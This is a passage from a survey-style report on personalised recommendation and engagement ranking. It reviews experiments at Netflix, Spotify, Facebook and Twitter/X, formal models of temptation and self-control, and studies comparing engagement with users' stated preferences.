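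The model also estimates how much a recommendation raises the chance that someone plays a title. If an average subscriber has a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing a title on a day when it isn't recommended, recommending it roughly triples that chance, to 3 in 10,000. For the people Netflix picks, the chance after the recommendation is about 30 in 10,000. The paper attributes about 15 of the 29 extra plays per 10,000 to Netflix picking people who were already more likely to play that kind of title. Another 2 come from the effect a recommendation has on an average subscriber, and the other 12 come from the chosen people responding more strongly than average. Moderately popular titles gain most from this targeting, because people find the big hits anyway and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience to target well.

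Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, describe a Spotify experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen offered each user a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group got podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details. The other got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country. Compared with the popular podcasts, the personalised ones raised podcast streams per user by 28.9% and the number of people who tried any podcast by 36.3%.

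Spotify's 29% increase is much larger than Netflix's 12%, even though Spotify's comparison group already had suggestions tailored to people like them. But the experiment counted only podcasts, among people who had not listened to any there before. A small amount of listening is easier to raise by a large percentage than a large amount, and an hour of podcasts counted as a gain even if it replaced an hour of music. The result shows that music taste is a good guide to podcast taste, but not that personalisation makes people use Spotify 29% more overall.

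### Two months of improvements

Aridor and colleagues report a holdout experiment at Netflix with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender that was in use at the start. The treatment group got each update as Netflix released it, including new model architectures, new weights on plays and thumbs ratings, and separate rankers for particular parts of the app.

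Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. If the same held for all of Netflix, where people watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, viewing would rise by about 360 million hours every six months.

The paper compares the 0.21% gain with the 4% gap between matrix factorisation and the current system, and estimates that two months of work produced about a twentieth of a decade's improvement. But a decade contains sixty two-month periods, and sixty gains of 0.21% would add up to about 13%. These two months may have been unusually good, some gains may fade or overlap with later ones, or the model's 4% may be too low.

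The updates also spread viewing more widely. Aridor and colleagues call the top 5% of titles by plays "superstars" and the bottom half the "long tail". Recommendations and plays shifted from the superstars to the titles in between, while the long tail hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to how much data each title has. When a recommender has only weak evidence about whether someone would like a lesser-known film, it recommends a hit instead. Better models need less evidence, so they do this less often, but the most obscure titles have too little data even for them.

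### Newest first

On social media, the obvious alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to compare the two on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a largely chronological one for three months. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues.

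The companies' own comparisons also show higher engagement with personalised feeds. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed that kept its safety and variety rules. After ten days their time on the service had dropped by 3% and was still falling. Twitter has kept about 1% of its users on a chronological feed since it introduced ranking in 2016. A 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

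Cunningham, summarising such experiments, writes that ranking feeds for engagement typically raises the number of daily users by 1 to 9% in the long term, and time spent by 10 to 99%. The ranges are shorthand for "single digits" and "double digits", not measured limits. He adds that the true effect on a whole service would be larger, because when one person spends less time on Facebook, her friends have fewer posts and comments to read, and these experiments do not measure that.

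Researchers can also test ranked feeds without the company's help, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they recruited active US users through the survey firm YouGov and paid them to stay on either the ranked or the chronological tab for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, before it began.

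Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of self-reported use by 0.14 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06 SD, which could be chance. The margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude from the experiment that turning ranking on affects engagement more than turning it off. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

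The asymmetry was clearer for political opinions. Turning the ranked feed on moved people's views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, and turning it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed people posts by conservative activists, some people followed those activists, and the activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

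If past recommendations influenced whom a long-time user follows, they still affect what appears in her chronological feed. An experiment that switches her to newest-first order removes the current ranking but not this earlier influence, so it could understate how much ranking has added to engagement.

### Why the figures differ

The studies also differ in whether they report the loss from removing personalisation or the gain from adding it. A 20% loss from removing a ranked feed is the same as a 25% gain from adding it, because going from 80 to 100 is a 25% rise. The table converts the results to gains over the simpler version. It leaves out the X experiment, which reports its results in standard deviations.

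| Source | Service | Simpler version | Length | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Netflix | random titles | simulation | days with a play | 19% |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Netflix | most popular titles | simulation | days with a play | 14% |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Netflix | older personalisation | simulation | days with a play | 4% |
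| Aridor and colleagues | Netflix | version from up to two months earlier | 60 days | viewing hours | 0.37% |
| Holtz and colleagues | Spotify | podcasts popular in the user's group | 2 weeks | podcast streams | 29% |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook | largely chronological feed | 3 months | time spent | 25% |
| Guess and colleagues | Instagram | largely chronological feed | 3 months | time spent | 11% |
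| Cunningham and colleagues | Twitter | chronological feed | since 2016 | posts seen per day | 61% |

The length of the tests accounts for some of the spread between the feed experiments. If the 3% drop that Facebook saw after ten days in 2018 had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 27% after 90 days and averaged 13.5% over the period. That isn't far from the 20% average in 2020, although the two tests used different feeds and different users. Cunningham thinks the 2020 effect was probably still growing over the three months. A one-week test of the same change might have found almost no effect, and a company relying on it would have badly underestimated how much ranking increases time spent.

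The effect can also fade quickly. Soon after Spotify's two-week test of personalised podcast recommendations ended, the gap between the groups shrank, and on some measures it disappeared, so Spotify had to continue the recommendations to maintain the gain.

The measures also differ. The Netflix simulation counts someone who plays one episode the same as someone who watches six. Twitter's figure counts posts, and a person can scroll past many of them in a minute. Even with the same measure in the same experiment, the effect on Facebook was about twice as large as on Instagram, so no single figure for "social media" would be very useful.

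The chronological experiments also may not measure personalisation, because users already personalise a chronological feed by choosing which accounts to follow. The ranked feed on X changes the order of posts, adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and favours posts that are popular with everyone. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Some of the extra engagement on X may therefore come from showing people popular posts, which needs little knowledge of the individual. The experiment had no group that saw only the most popular posts, so it can't separate the effect of popularity from that of personalisation. Experiments on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin have more directly tested the effect of removing personalisation.

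Ranked feeds also filter posts for quality, which can bring people back apart from any effect of personalisation. Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also contained less uncivil language. People may have spent less time on the chronological feeds partly because the selection of posts was worse.

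### More matches or longer sessions

A recommender can raise engagement by helping people find things they would otherwise have missed, or by keeping them watching after they would have stopped. Both appear in the log as more viewing, but some of the experiments give enough detail to tell them apart.

The Spotify gain came entirely from new listeners. Holtz and colleagues estimated separate effects for people who would have tried a podcast whichever shelf they saw and for people who tried one only because of the personal picks. People who needed the personal picks streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer with personal picks than with popular ones. The personal picks therefore seem to have matched people with a first podcast rather than led existing listeners to stream more. The design made this result more likely, since the shelf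 disappeared once someone streamed or followed a podcast.

On Netflix, the number of plays rose by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. Hours rose by 0.37%, so the average play became slightly shorter. Slightly more than half of the gain in hours came from subscribers watching on more days, and the rest came from more viewing per day. Subscribers were also 0.47% more likely to play something when they visited.

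Aridor and colleagues checked whether these were good matches by measuring whether people kept watching what they started and whether they gave it a thumbs up. The number of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number of thumbs up rose by 0.57%. But people also started more titles, and the shares of started titles that they watched for 30 minutes or gave a thumbs up both fell slightly. Other measures of average quality showed no clear change.

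The updated recommender gave people more programmes they liked, but they did not like a typical programme any more than before. A plausible reason is that the more titles a subscriber plays, the less well each new one tends to suit her, and the update got people to play more. The researchers tried to correct for this effect but could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

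On social media, by contrast, ranking adds much more to time spent than to the number of daily users, by Cunningham's ranges. If daily users rise by 5% and total time by 30%, each daily user is spending about 24% longer. So most of the gain comes from longer use by people who would have opened the app anyway. That could still be good matching, since people who find more of interest have a reason to stay. But the published results of feed experiments include nothing like Netflix's thumbs ratings or completion rates to check this, and time spent isn't enough to tell.

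### Whether the extra engagement benefits people

The best evidence that personalisation benefits people comes from shopping. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which the Netflix study identifies as Wayfair, a furniture seller. One group saw products in a personalised order, and everyone in the other group saw the same bestseller ranking. The personalised order led people to look at more products and buy more.

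More sales might only mean that the retailer had become better at selling, so the researchers built a model of how people search and choose. They used it to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they give up for them. They also used the rankings to infer what the retailer was trying to maximise. The ranking put some weight on profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. The researchers suggest that a retailer may have good reason to rank in its customers' interest, because satisfied customers come back.

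This is a stronger result than a rise in clicks, and it counts against the idea that a ranking that profits a company must harm its customers. But it is harder to extend to video, where researchers can't use prices to value a viewer's choices. Someone who pays $50 more for one lamp than another shows roughly how much she prefers it. A Netflix subscriber pays the same whatever she watches, and most social media users pay nothing, so researchers have no comparable way to value an extra hour.

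The Netflix study that simulated simpler recommenders makes no precise claim about what subscribers gain. The paper, written entirely by Netflix employees and contractors, says that higher retention should reflect a benefit to viewers. But a recommendation could affect viewing for several reasons, and the bonus *β* combines them. It might tell a subscriber about a film she would love and had never heard of, which plainly benefits her. The film might also just be the largest picture on the screen when she is tired. Both would raise *β* by making her more likely to press play. The paper cites an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that information about films plays a meaningful part, so the bonus is probably not due to prominence alone.

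Aridor and colleagues are more willing to treat higher engagement as a sign that viewers are better served. They argue that people will play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. But in their model, people choose by a title's true value to them plus a bonus for being recommended. Suppose a film is worth −0.5 to a viewer, doing something else is worth 0, and the bonus is 1. The film scores 0.5, so she watches it. If the bonus reflects the time she saved by not having to search, she may well be better off. If it reflects only the film's prominence, she would have been better off doing something else, even though measured engagement would still rise in the experiment.

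Paid video services also have their own reasons to steer people. In *Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang et al. (2021) report a randomised experiment in a video-on-demand service and reach a less reassuring conclusion than Donnelly and colleagues. They ask whether recommenders take too much of the surplus from consumers, and write that their results may call for closer scrutiny.

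## Why viewing time can rise while its value to the viewer falls

A recommender can leave viewers worse off even if the company running it only wants to please them, because watching uses up time. In a hypothetical example, watching is worth 2 units a minute to a viewer for the first 20 minutes, while the feed still has what she came for, and 0.5 units a minute after that. Anything else she could do is worth 1 unit a minute. If she stops at 20 minutes, she gets 40 units from watching and gives up 20, so she is 20 units ahead. If she continues to 60 minutes, she gets 60 units and gives up 60, so tripling her watch time leaves her with no net gain. At 90 minutes, she would be 15 units behind.

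A viewer may get something out of every minute she watches, and honestly tell a survey that the hour was pleasant, but still have been better off doing something else. The service has no record of what else she could have done.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why she might keep watching past 20 minutes, and not all of them involve weak self-control.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

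Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave the example of the party guest and the crisps, treat each viewer as two decision-makers. The reflective self, which they call "system 2", decides whether to open the app and judges what the visit was worth. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the item on the screen. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. In the model, the service's goal is to make the viewer happy, but it can observe only how long she stays.

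She sees a stream of items one after another. Three numbers describe the stream:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When one does, she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.
- *q*, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her.
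- *v*, or value, is what an item is worth to the reflective self, on average, while the interest lasts.

A fourth number, *W*, is the worth of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.

While the reflective self is still interested, each item leaves her *v* − *W* better off, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each of them costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the two phases together gives the expected session length, E[*T*], and the expected net gain, E[*S*]:

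E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second formula comes out negative, the reflective self sees this coming and doesn't open the app, so both figures are zero.

The table applies the formulas to four invented feeds, with *W* set to 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
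| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.95 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

If the service tests the more moreish feed against the starting feed, session length nearly doubles, but the viewer loses nine-tenths of her gain. If it tests the feed with more lasting interest, both session length and her gain double. An engineer who looks only at session length can't tell these results apart.

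Suppose the service keeps making the starting feed more moreish. Sessions lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.91. At that point she watches 20 items on average and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with no gain. The company would see a user's engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, as may have happened with the woman who deleted her video app in spring.

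In this model, the reflective self can always stay away, so a viewer never expects to be worse off for opening the app, although a particular visit can turn out badly. The model therefore supports the complaint that engagement ranking serves people less well than it could. The stronger complaint, that people would be better off without the service, requires the added assumption that they misjudge how a visit will go, whereas the paper assumes that they judge this correctly on average. The paper also leaves out habits that build up with use.

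### Crisps and salad

Whether longer sessions help or harm the viewer depends on which combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* are available to the service, which Kleinberg and colleagues call a "content manifold". They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the one that benefits the viewer most, it must either be more moreish than that feed or have a longer span and a lower value per item. If it isn't more moreish, the extra length must come from a longer span, which would also increase her gain unless each item were worth less.

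The padded feed in the table has a long span and low value. It might be a plumbing course that takes 20 short videos to cover what 10 could have. The viewer stays only until she knows how to fix the tap, so the extra viewing isn't a failure of self-control.

Maximising session length works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If *p* is never above *α*, and every *v* is within *β* of some typical value *v*₀, then choosing the longest sessions costs the viewer at most

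2*β* E[*T**] + *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*)

where E[*T**] is the session length under the feed that is best for her. If *α* and *β* are both 0.1, the typical value is 2 and the best session is 10 items long, she loses at most about 2.2 units out of a gain of roughly 10.

Salad meets these conditions fairly well, so a host can safely refill the bowl that empties fastest. If the bowls hold crisps, the one that empties fastest may just hold the ones that are hardest to stop eating. A video service has a harder job than a host or a restaurant because it rarely observes what a video was worth to the viewer, whereas a restaurant can find out what is in its food. The service also picks from an enormous stock that changes daily, which the paper compares to a host who can bioengineer crisps so that people eat as many as possible.

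Moreishness isn't always bad, since a clip that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more fun. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, with *q* at 0.9 and *W* at 1. As *p* rises from zero to about 0.68, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12 and the viewer's gain grows from 10 to nearly 15. After that her gain shrinks, reaching zero when sessions reach their maximum of about 30 items. A company could correctly find that its early increases in engagement had pleased people, then undo all the benefit by raising engagement further in the same way.

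Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out which kind of content a service has. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably more moreish, like crisps. Autoplay gives viewers fewer chances to reflect on whether to continue, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

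Break reminders have the opposite effect. In the model, mixing two kinds of content averages their parameters, and a break counts as an item with little value and little moreishness. Suppose breaks replace one item in ten on the more moreish feed, and each break is worth nothing, never hooks her and leaves her interest intact. Sessions then fall from 19 items to about 15, and her gain rises from 1 to 4.6. On the starting feed, which had no moreishness, the same breaks would cut her gain from 10 to 8.9.

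Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if that content makes them stay longer. In their model, a subscription service has no such incentive, because harmful content reduces what people will pay. That result holds only without network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people use it. With network effects, a user might keep paying for a harmful feed because all her friends are on it.

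### Worthwhile titles that nobody picks

The two-selves model is mainly about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item they pick. In their model, every item has some enrichment, which is its real worth to a particular viewer, and some temptation, which is its pull on her whatever it is worth. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

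choice score = *λ* × enrichment + (1 − *λ*) × temptation

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. She can also do something outside the service, which has a choice score of its own. Here is an invented case with *λ* at 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
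| Celebrity quarrel | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

A service that ranks by predicted clicks shows her the quarrel, and she gets 2 units of enrichment. A service that recommends only the most worthwhile title shows her the documentary, but she ignores it, scrolls in the other app and gets 1. She does best if the service recommends the science show, which is tempting enough for her to choose and gives her 6.

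If the service then adds the quarrel to the list, she picks it and drops back to 2. In standard models an extra recommendation can't do much harm, because people can ignore it. In this model it can do any amount of harm if it is tempting and bad enough.

One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

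What a service should recommend therefore depends on the alternative. Suppose the viewer is a student who would otherwise be revising for an exam, and revision has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Its choice score is 3.25, so she would choose even the documentary over revising. The best thing the service could do is recommend nothing, or something with a lower choice score than revision, which a company with a watch-time target would be unlikely to do.

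Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what she gets if she turns it down:

P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternative

The proof assumes that the service knows everything except which alternative the viewer has at that moment. In practice, the service would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from people's choices and ratings, assuming that people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating something than when choosing it.

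In simulations with 1,000 artificial viewers and 250 items, this strategy gave viewers more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation alone or by enrichment alone. That result is unsurprising, because the artificial viewers chose by the same formula that the strategy assumes. When the service's own items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept viewers away from those less enriching alternatives.

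The researchers also used real ratings from the film site MovieLens, but they had to simulate people's choices because the records don't show which films people had turned down. The tests show that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that people do. The researchers say the model suits services like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose a title, better than feeds where people consume each item almost as soon as it appears.

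### Tastes that a service never discovers

A service that maximises engagement can give even a viewer with perfect self-control less value than it could. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), viewers always pick what they like best from what they see, and the problem lies in what the service learns about them.

On each visit, the service in the model recommends a small set of items (two in the simplest version), each either popular or niche. Popular items have a known value to people, but the value of niche items varies from person to person, and the service can learn it only by offering them and recording what people choose. Engagement measures whether someone picked an item, not how much she liked it.

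Suppose a popular video is worth 2 units to everyone, and a video about restoring clocks is worth 10 to one viewer in ten. When the service offers two popular videos, viewers watch one of them on 95% of visits. This includes the clock enthusiasts, who settle for a popular video because they don't know anything better is available. If the service replaces one of the two with a clock video, the enthusiasts still watch something on 95% of visits, but the other viewers have less to choose from and watch on only 94%.

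The trial lowers average engagement by 0.9 percentage points, and the service can never recover the loss, because the enthusiasts were already watching as often as they would. A service that maximises engagement therefore doesn't run the trial, even though identifying the enthusiasts would raise the average value of a visit from 1.9 units to 2.66, an increase of 40%. The drop in engagement is small because the service can offer a niche item beside a popular one, so people who don't care for the niche item still have something to watch.

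Aridor and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with their model of Netflix. A better recommender steers people with less common tastes from the popular default to the title they would like best, and engagement rises because some of them would otherwise have watched nothing. The two models differ in what people do when the recommendations are poor. The company gains engagement by finding out what people really like if they would otherwise give up and do something else, but not if they would settle for a hit.

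A field experiment on a video service suggests that exploring users' tastes can increase engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a campaign, meant to improve users' welfare, that changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to them each day. Their later engagement rose substantially. The paper's explanation is that the system learned about tastes it had missed from the unusual recommendations, which improved its later matches. The paper does not establish whether the users were better off, and it notes that higher engagement may work against the purpose of such a campaign.

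### Appeal and hidden quality

People also have to choose most things before they know how good those things are. Cunningham argues that engagement therefore measures immediate appeal, and gives the example of apples sold by their looks. In his small model of how publishers respond, honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines. The most clickable headlines are therefore disproportionately false, even if most publishers are honest.

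Readers learn to be sceptical of exciting headlines, but false stories still leave them worse off. Suppose a headline promises a reader a benefit of *s*, which she gets only if the story is true. Dishonest publishers choose the most exciting headlines until readers trust these so little that they click on them no more often than on milder ones. In equilibrium, every headline that promises less than some level *κ* is true. Above that level, the share of true headlines is *κ*/*s*, so a headline that promises twice *κ* is true half the time, and one that promises five times *κ* is true a fifth of the time. Readers judge these odds correctly, but they would still be better off if the service removed the false stories.

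Some evidence for this comes from inside the companies. Cunningham reports that Facebook demoted posts whose titles withheld or exaggerated information, along with other kinds of post that got high engagement but gave people a bad experience. In most cases, Facebook's experiments showed that demoting these posts made people more likely to keep using the service in the long run.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. Ranking by engagement rewards both, and the paper finds, in theory and in a Twitter dataset, that quality and tricks tend to occur together, so engagement is some guide to quality. But once creators have adapted to the ranking, users can end up worse off than with random recommendations. An A/B test on a few users would miss this change in what creators make, as tests of chronological feeds do.

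### The case for trusting choices

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that choices are still better evidence than anything people say. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, explains why economists tend to agree. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in the town centre and then buy their books online. Saying in a survey that one likes documentaries takes almost no effort, whereas watching one takes up an evening.

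Survey results can also reflect the company's own opinions. Cunningham writes that platforms often try several wordings of a survey question and choose one by comparing the answers with internal measures of how sensitive the content is. A company that says it is overriding people's clicks to follow their stated wishes may therefore be enforcing its own taste. This objection is serious, though it is stronger against some of the models than others.

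In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so that choice is good evidence of what the viewer wants, but her decision to watch a fifteenth clip may not be. A company could respect her choices by giving more weight to those she makes with some thought, such as coming back or setting herself a time limit. This isn't paternalistic, because the standard is still her own. Joe Edelman of the School for Social Design answers the charge of paternalism similarly, saying that people do know best but their revealed preferences aren't conclusive evidence of what they value.

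The model assumes that the reflective self is right, but someone who thinks she should watch less comedy may be undervaluing it out of snobbery. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that watching a smoker light up doesn't reveal whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. For the same reason, long viewing sessions are not proof of either value or harm. Self-control problems are common, however. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence that they affect up to 60% of social media users.

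The objection is strongest against the temptation model. To separate enrichment from temptation, Anwar and colleagues have to assume that ratings are a better guide than choices to what people truly value, which defenders of revealed preference deny. If people give documentaries five stars to look clever, the method will recommend films that they admire but don't enjoy. The student's case is also awkward, because a service that shows her nothing so that she will revise has made a judgement about her life, even if it first asked her how much she valued revision.

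The objection does not weaken the model of popular and niche tastes. Viewers in the model choose perfectly, but their choice between two popular videos doesn't show whether they would have preferred a clock video that the service didn't offer. Offering the clock video would change their options without overriding their choices. Believers in revealed preference should want the service to explore more, because they would learn more about what people prefer.

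Quality is hard to measure when readers can't judge it themselves. A click on a headline shows what the reader expected, and her later behaviour is better evidence only if she finds out whether the story was true. With many health claims and news stories, she never does. Asking her doesn't help much either, because people often rate misinformation as informative, as Cunningham found. Someone else then has to judge whether the story is accurate, which makes the charge of paternalism unavoidable. Accepting that charge seems reasonable on questions of fact, since hardly anyone wants to be misinformed.

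Defenders can also argue that viewers who dislike their recommendations should stop clicking on them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this would take. In the model, a viewer's reflective self decides whether to start an item, the impulsive self decides how long to continue, and the recommender learns from what the viewer accepts and refuses. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. If she listens for 30 minutes whenever the service plays the singer and for 10 minutes when it plays something calm, she has to turn the singer down more than two-thirds of the time before a service that maximises listening time would gain more by playing calm music.

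With each refusal, she gives up some music she would have enjoyed in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and that the horizon they need can be long. Those who don't look that far ahead keep getting whatever keeps their attention longest. Even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show dislike, can greatly shorten that horizon, because she can then object to a song without turning it off.

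## Whether viewers prefer what engagement ranking shows them

Models can explain how people might come to watch things they don't value, but not how often they do. To find that out, researchers can collect the items that an engagement-ranked feed and a simpler feed would each show a person, and ask her which ones she wants. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, and found almost no earlier studies that had tried.

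### Two Twitter feeds, rated post by post

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website that pays people for online tasks. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed and covered the page while it worked so that they couldn't read the posts. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both lists, so the two lists together contained 17 or 18 distinct posts.

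Each person then answered questions about all of these posts, mixed together in random order. For each post, the main question was whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it, and they could answer yes, indifferent or no. They also said how the author seemed to feel, how the post made them feel, and whether it concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they rated its political leaning and said whether it had changed how they felt about the left and the right. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10, and people could take part up to four times over the two weeks. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,730 completed surveys.

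Milli and colleagues found that users preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one by 0.06 standard deviations (SD) overall, based on the spread in users' average ratings of their chronological feeds. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. On political posts, the ranked feed did worse than the chronological one by 0.18 SD, which would move the same person down to about the 43rd percentile. Since the ranked feed still did slightly better overall, it probably did better on non-political posts.

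The overall preference seems tiny compared with the large increase in reading in Twitter's long-running comparison of the two feeds. The two effects are on different scales, but if people read so much more of the ranked feed because they liked its posts much better, they would presumably have said so when asked. Some of the extra reading may have happened because a chronological feed can run out of new posts.

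Political posts in the ranked feed were also more likely to express anger (62%, compared with 52% in the chronological feed) and hostility towards the other political side (46%, compared with 38%). Readers felt angrier after reading posts from the ranked feed (by 0.27 SD), and also slightly more anxious, sadder and happier. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and a pleasant feed ought to bring people back. That was the only one of their five hypotheses that the results didn't support.

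Readers' own politics could have biased their judgement of how angry an author was, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the posts. Its labels gave much the same results.

After reading posts from the ranked feed, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side and 0.08 better about their own. These reactions to single posts were recorded straight after reading and may not last. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on such feelings in their three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

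### A feed built from people's answers

The researchers also used the survey answers to build a third feed for each person. They scored every post 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest, choosing at random between ties. If someone said yes to seven posts, was indifferent to six and said no to five, her new feed would contain the seven she wanted and three of the six she was indifferent to.

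This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking.

In Twitter's ranked feed, 16% of political posts came from the viewer's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The share from the viewer's own side barely rose, from 48% to 50%. Viewers may have rated the ranked political posts lower because the posts were angrier, or because more of them came from people they disagreed with. A service that followed viewers' stated preferences would show them less hostility but also less of the other side, which is a common complaint about feeds.

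Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined people's own group by race or religion. There, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Favouring one's own political side may therefore be more deliberate than favouring one's own race or religion.

A small change to the method avoided much of the trade-off. The three-point scale produces many ties, and when the researchers broke these in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, contained much less hostility, and did not show people more posts from their own side. In the example above, the woman would still get her seven posts, and the other three would be the least hostile of those she didn't mind. This suggests that a service could make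 a feed more civil and still satisfy people's stated preferences about as well.

The re-ranking has an unfair advantage, though, because it uses the same answers it is meant to satisfy. A real service would have to predict those answers. It would also choose from thousands of posts, whereas the researchers had fewer than 20, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A user might welcome a courteous post from an opponent, but the re-ranking couldn't show her one that wasn't in that small set.

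The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. Participants also had to answer the same questions about 20 posts, which is tiring. The researchers looked only at the first ten posts in each feed, but people read about 30 in a typical session. Past recommendations had probably shaped the chronological feeds too, as in the later experiment on X. X has since replaced the ranking system that the study tested, so the exact figures describe Twitter in early 2023.

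### Likes, replies and what people say they value

A newer study of X suggests that some kinds of engagement fit people's stated preferences much better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values each post expressed.

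They then used a rank correlation to compare the order of each person's own values with the order in which those values appeared in the person's feed. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their values, so people had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well. But the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

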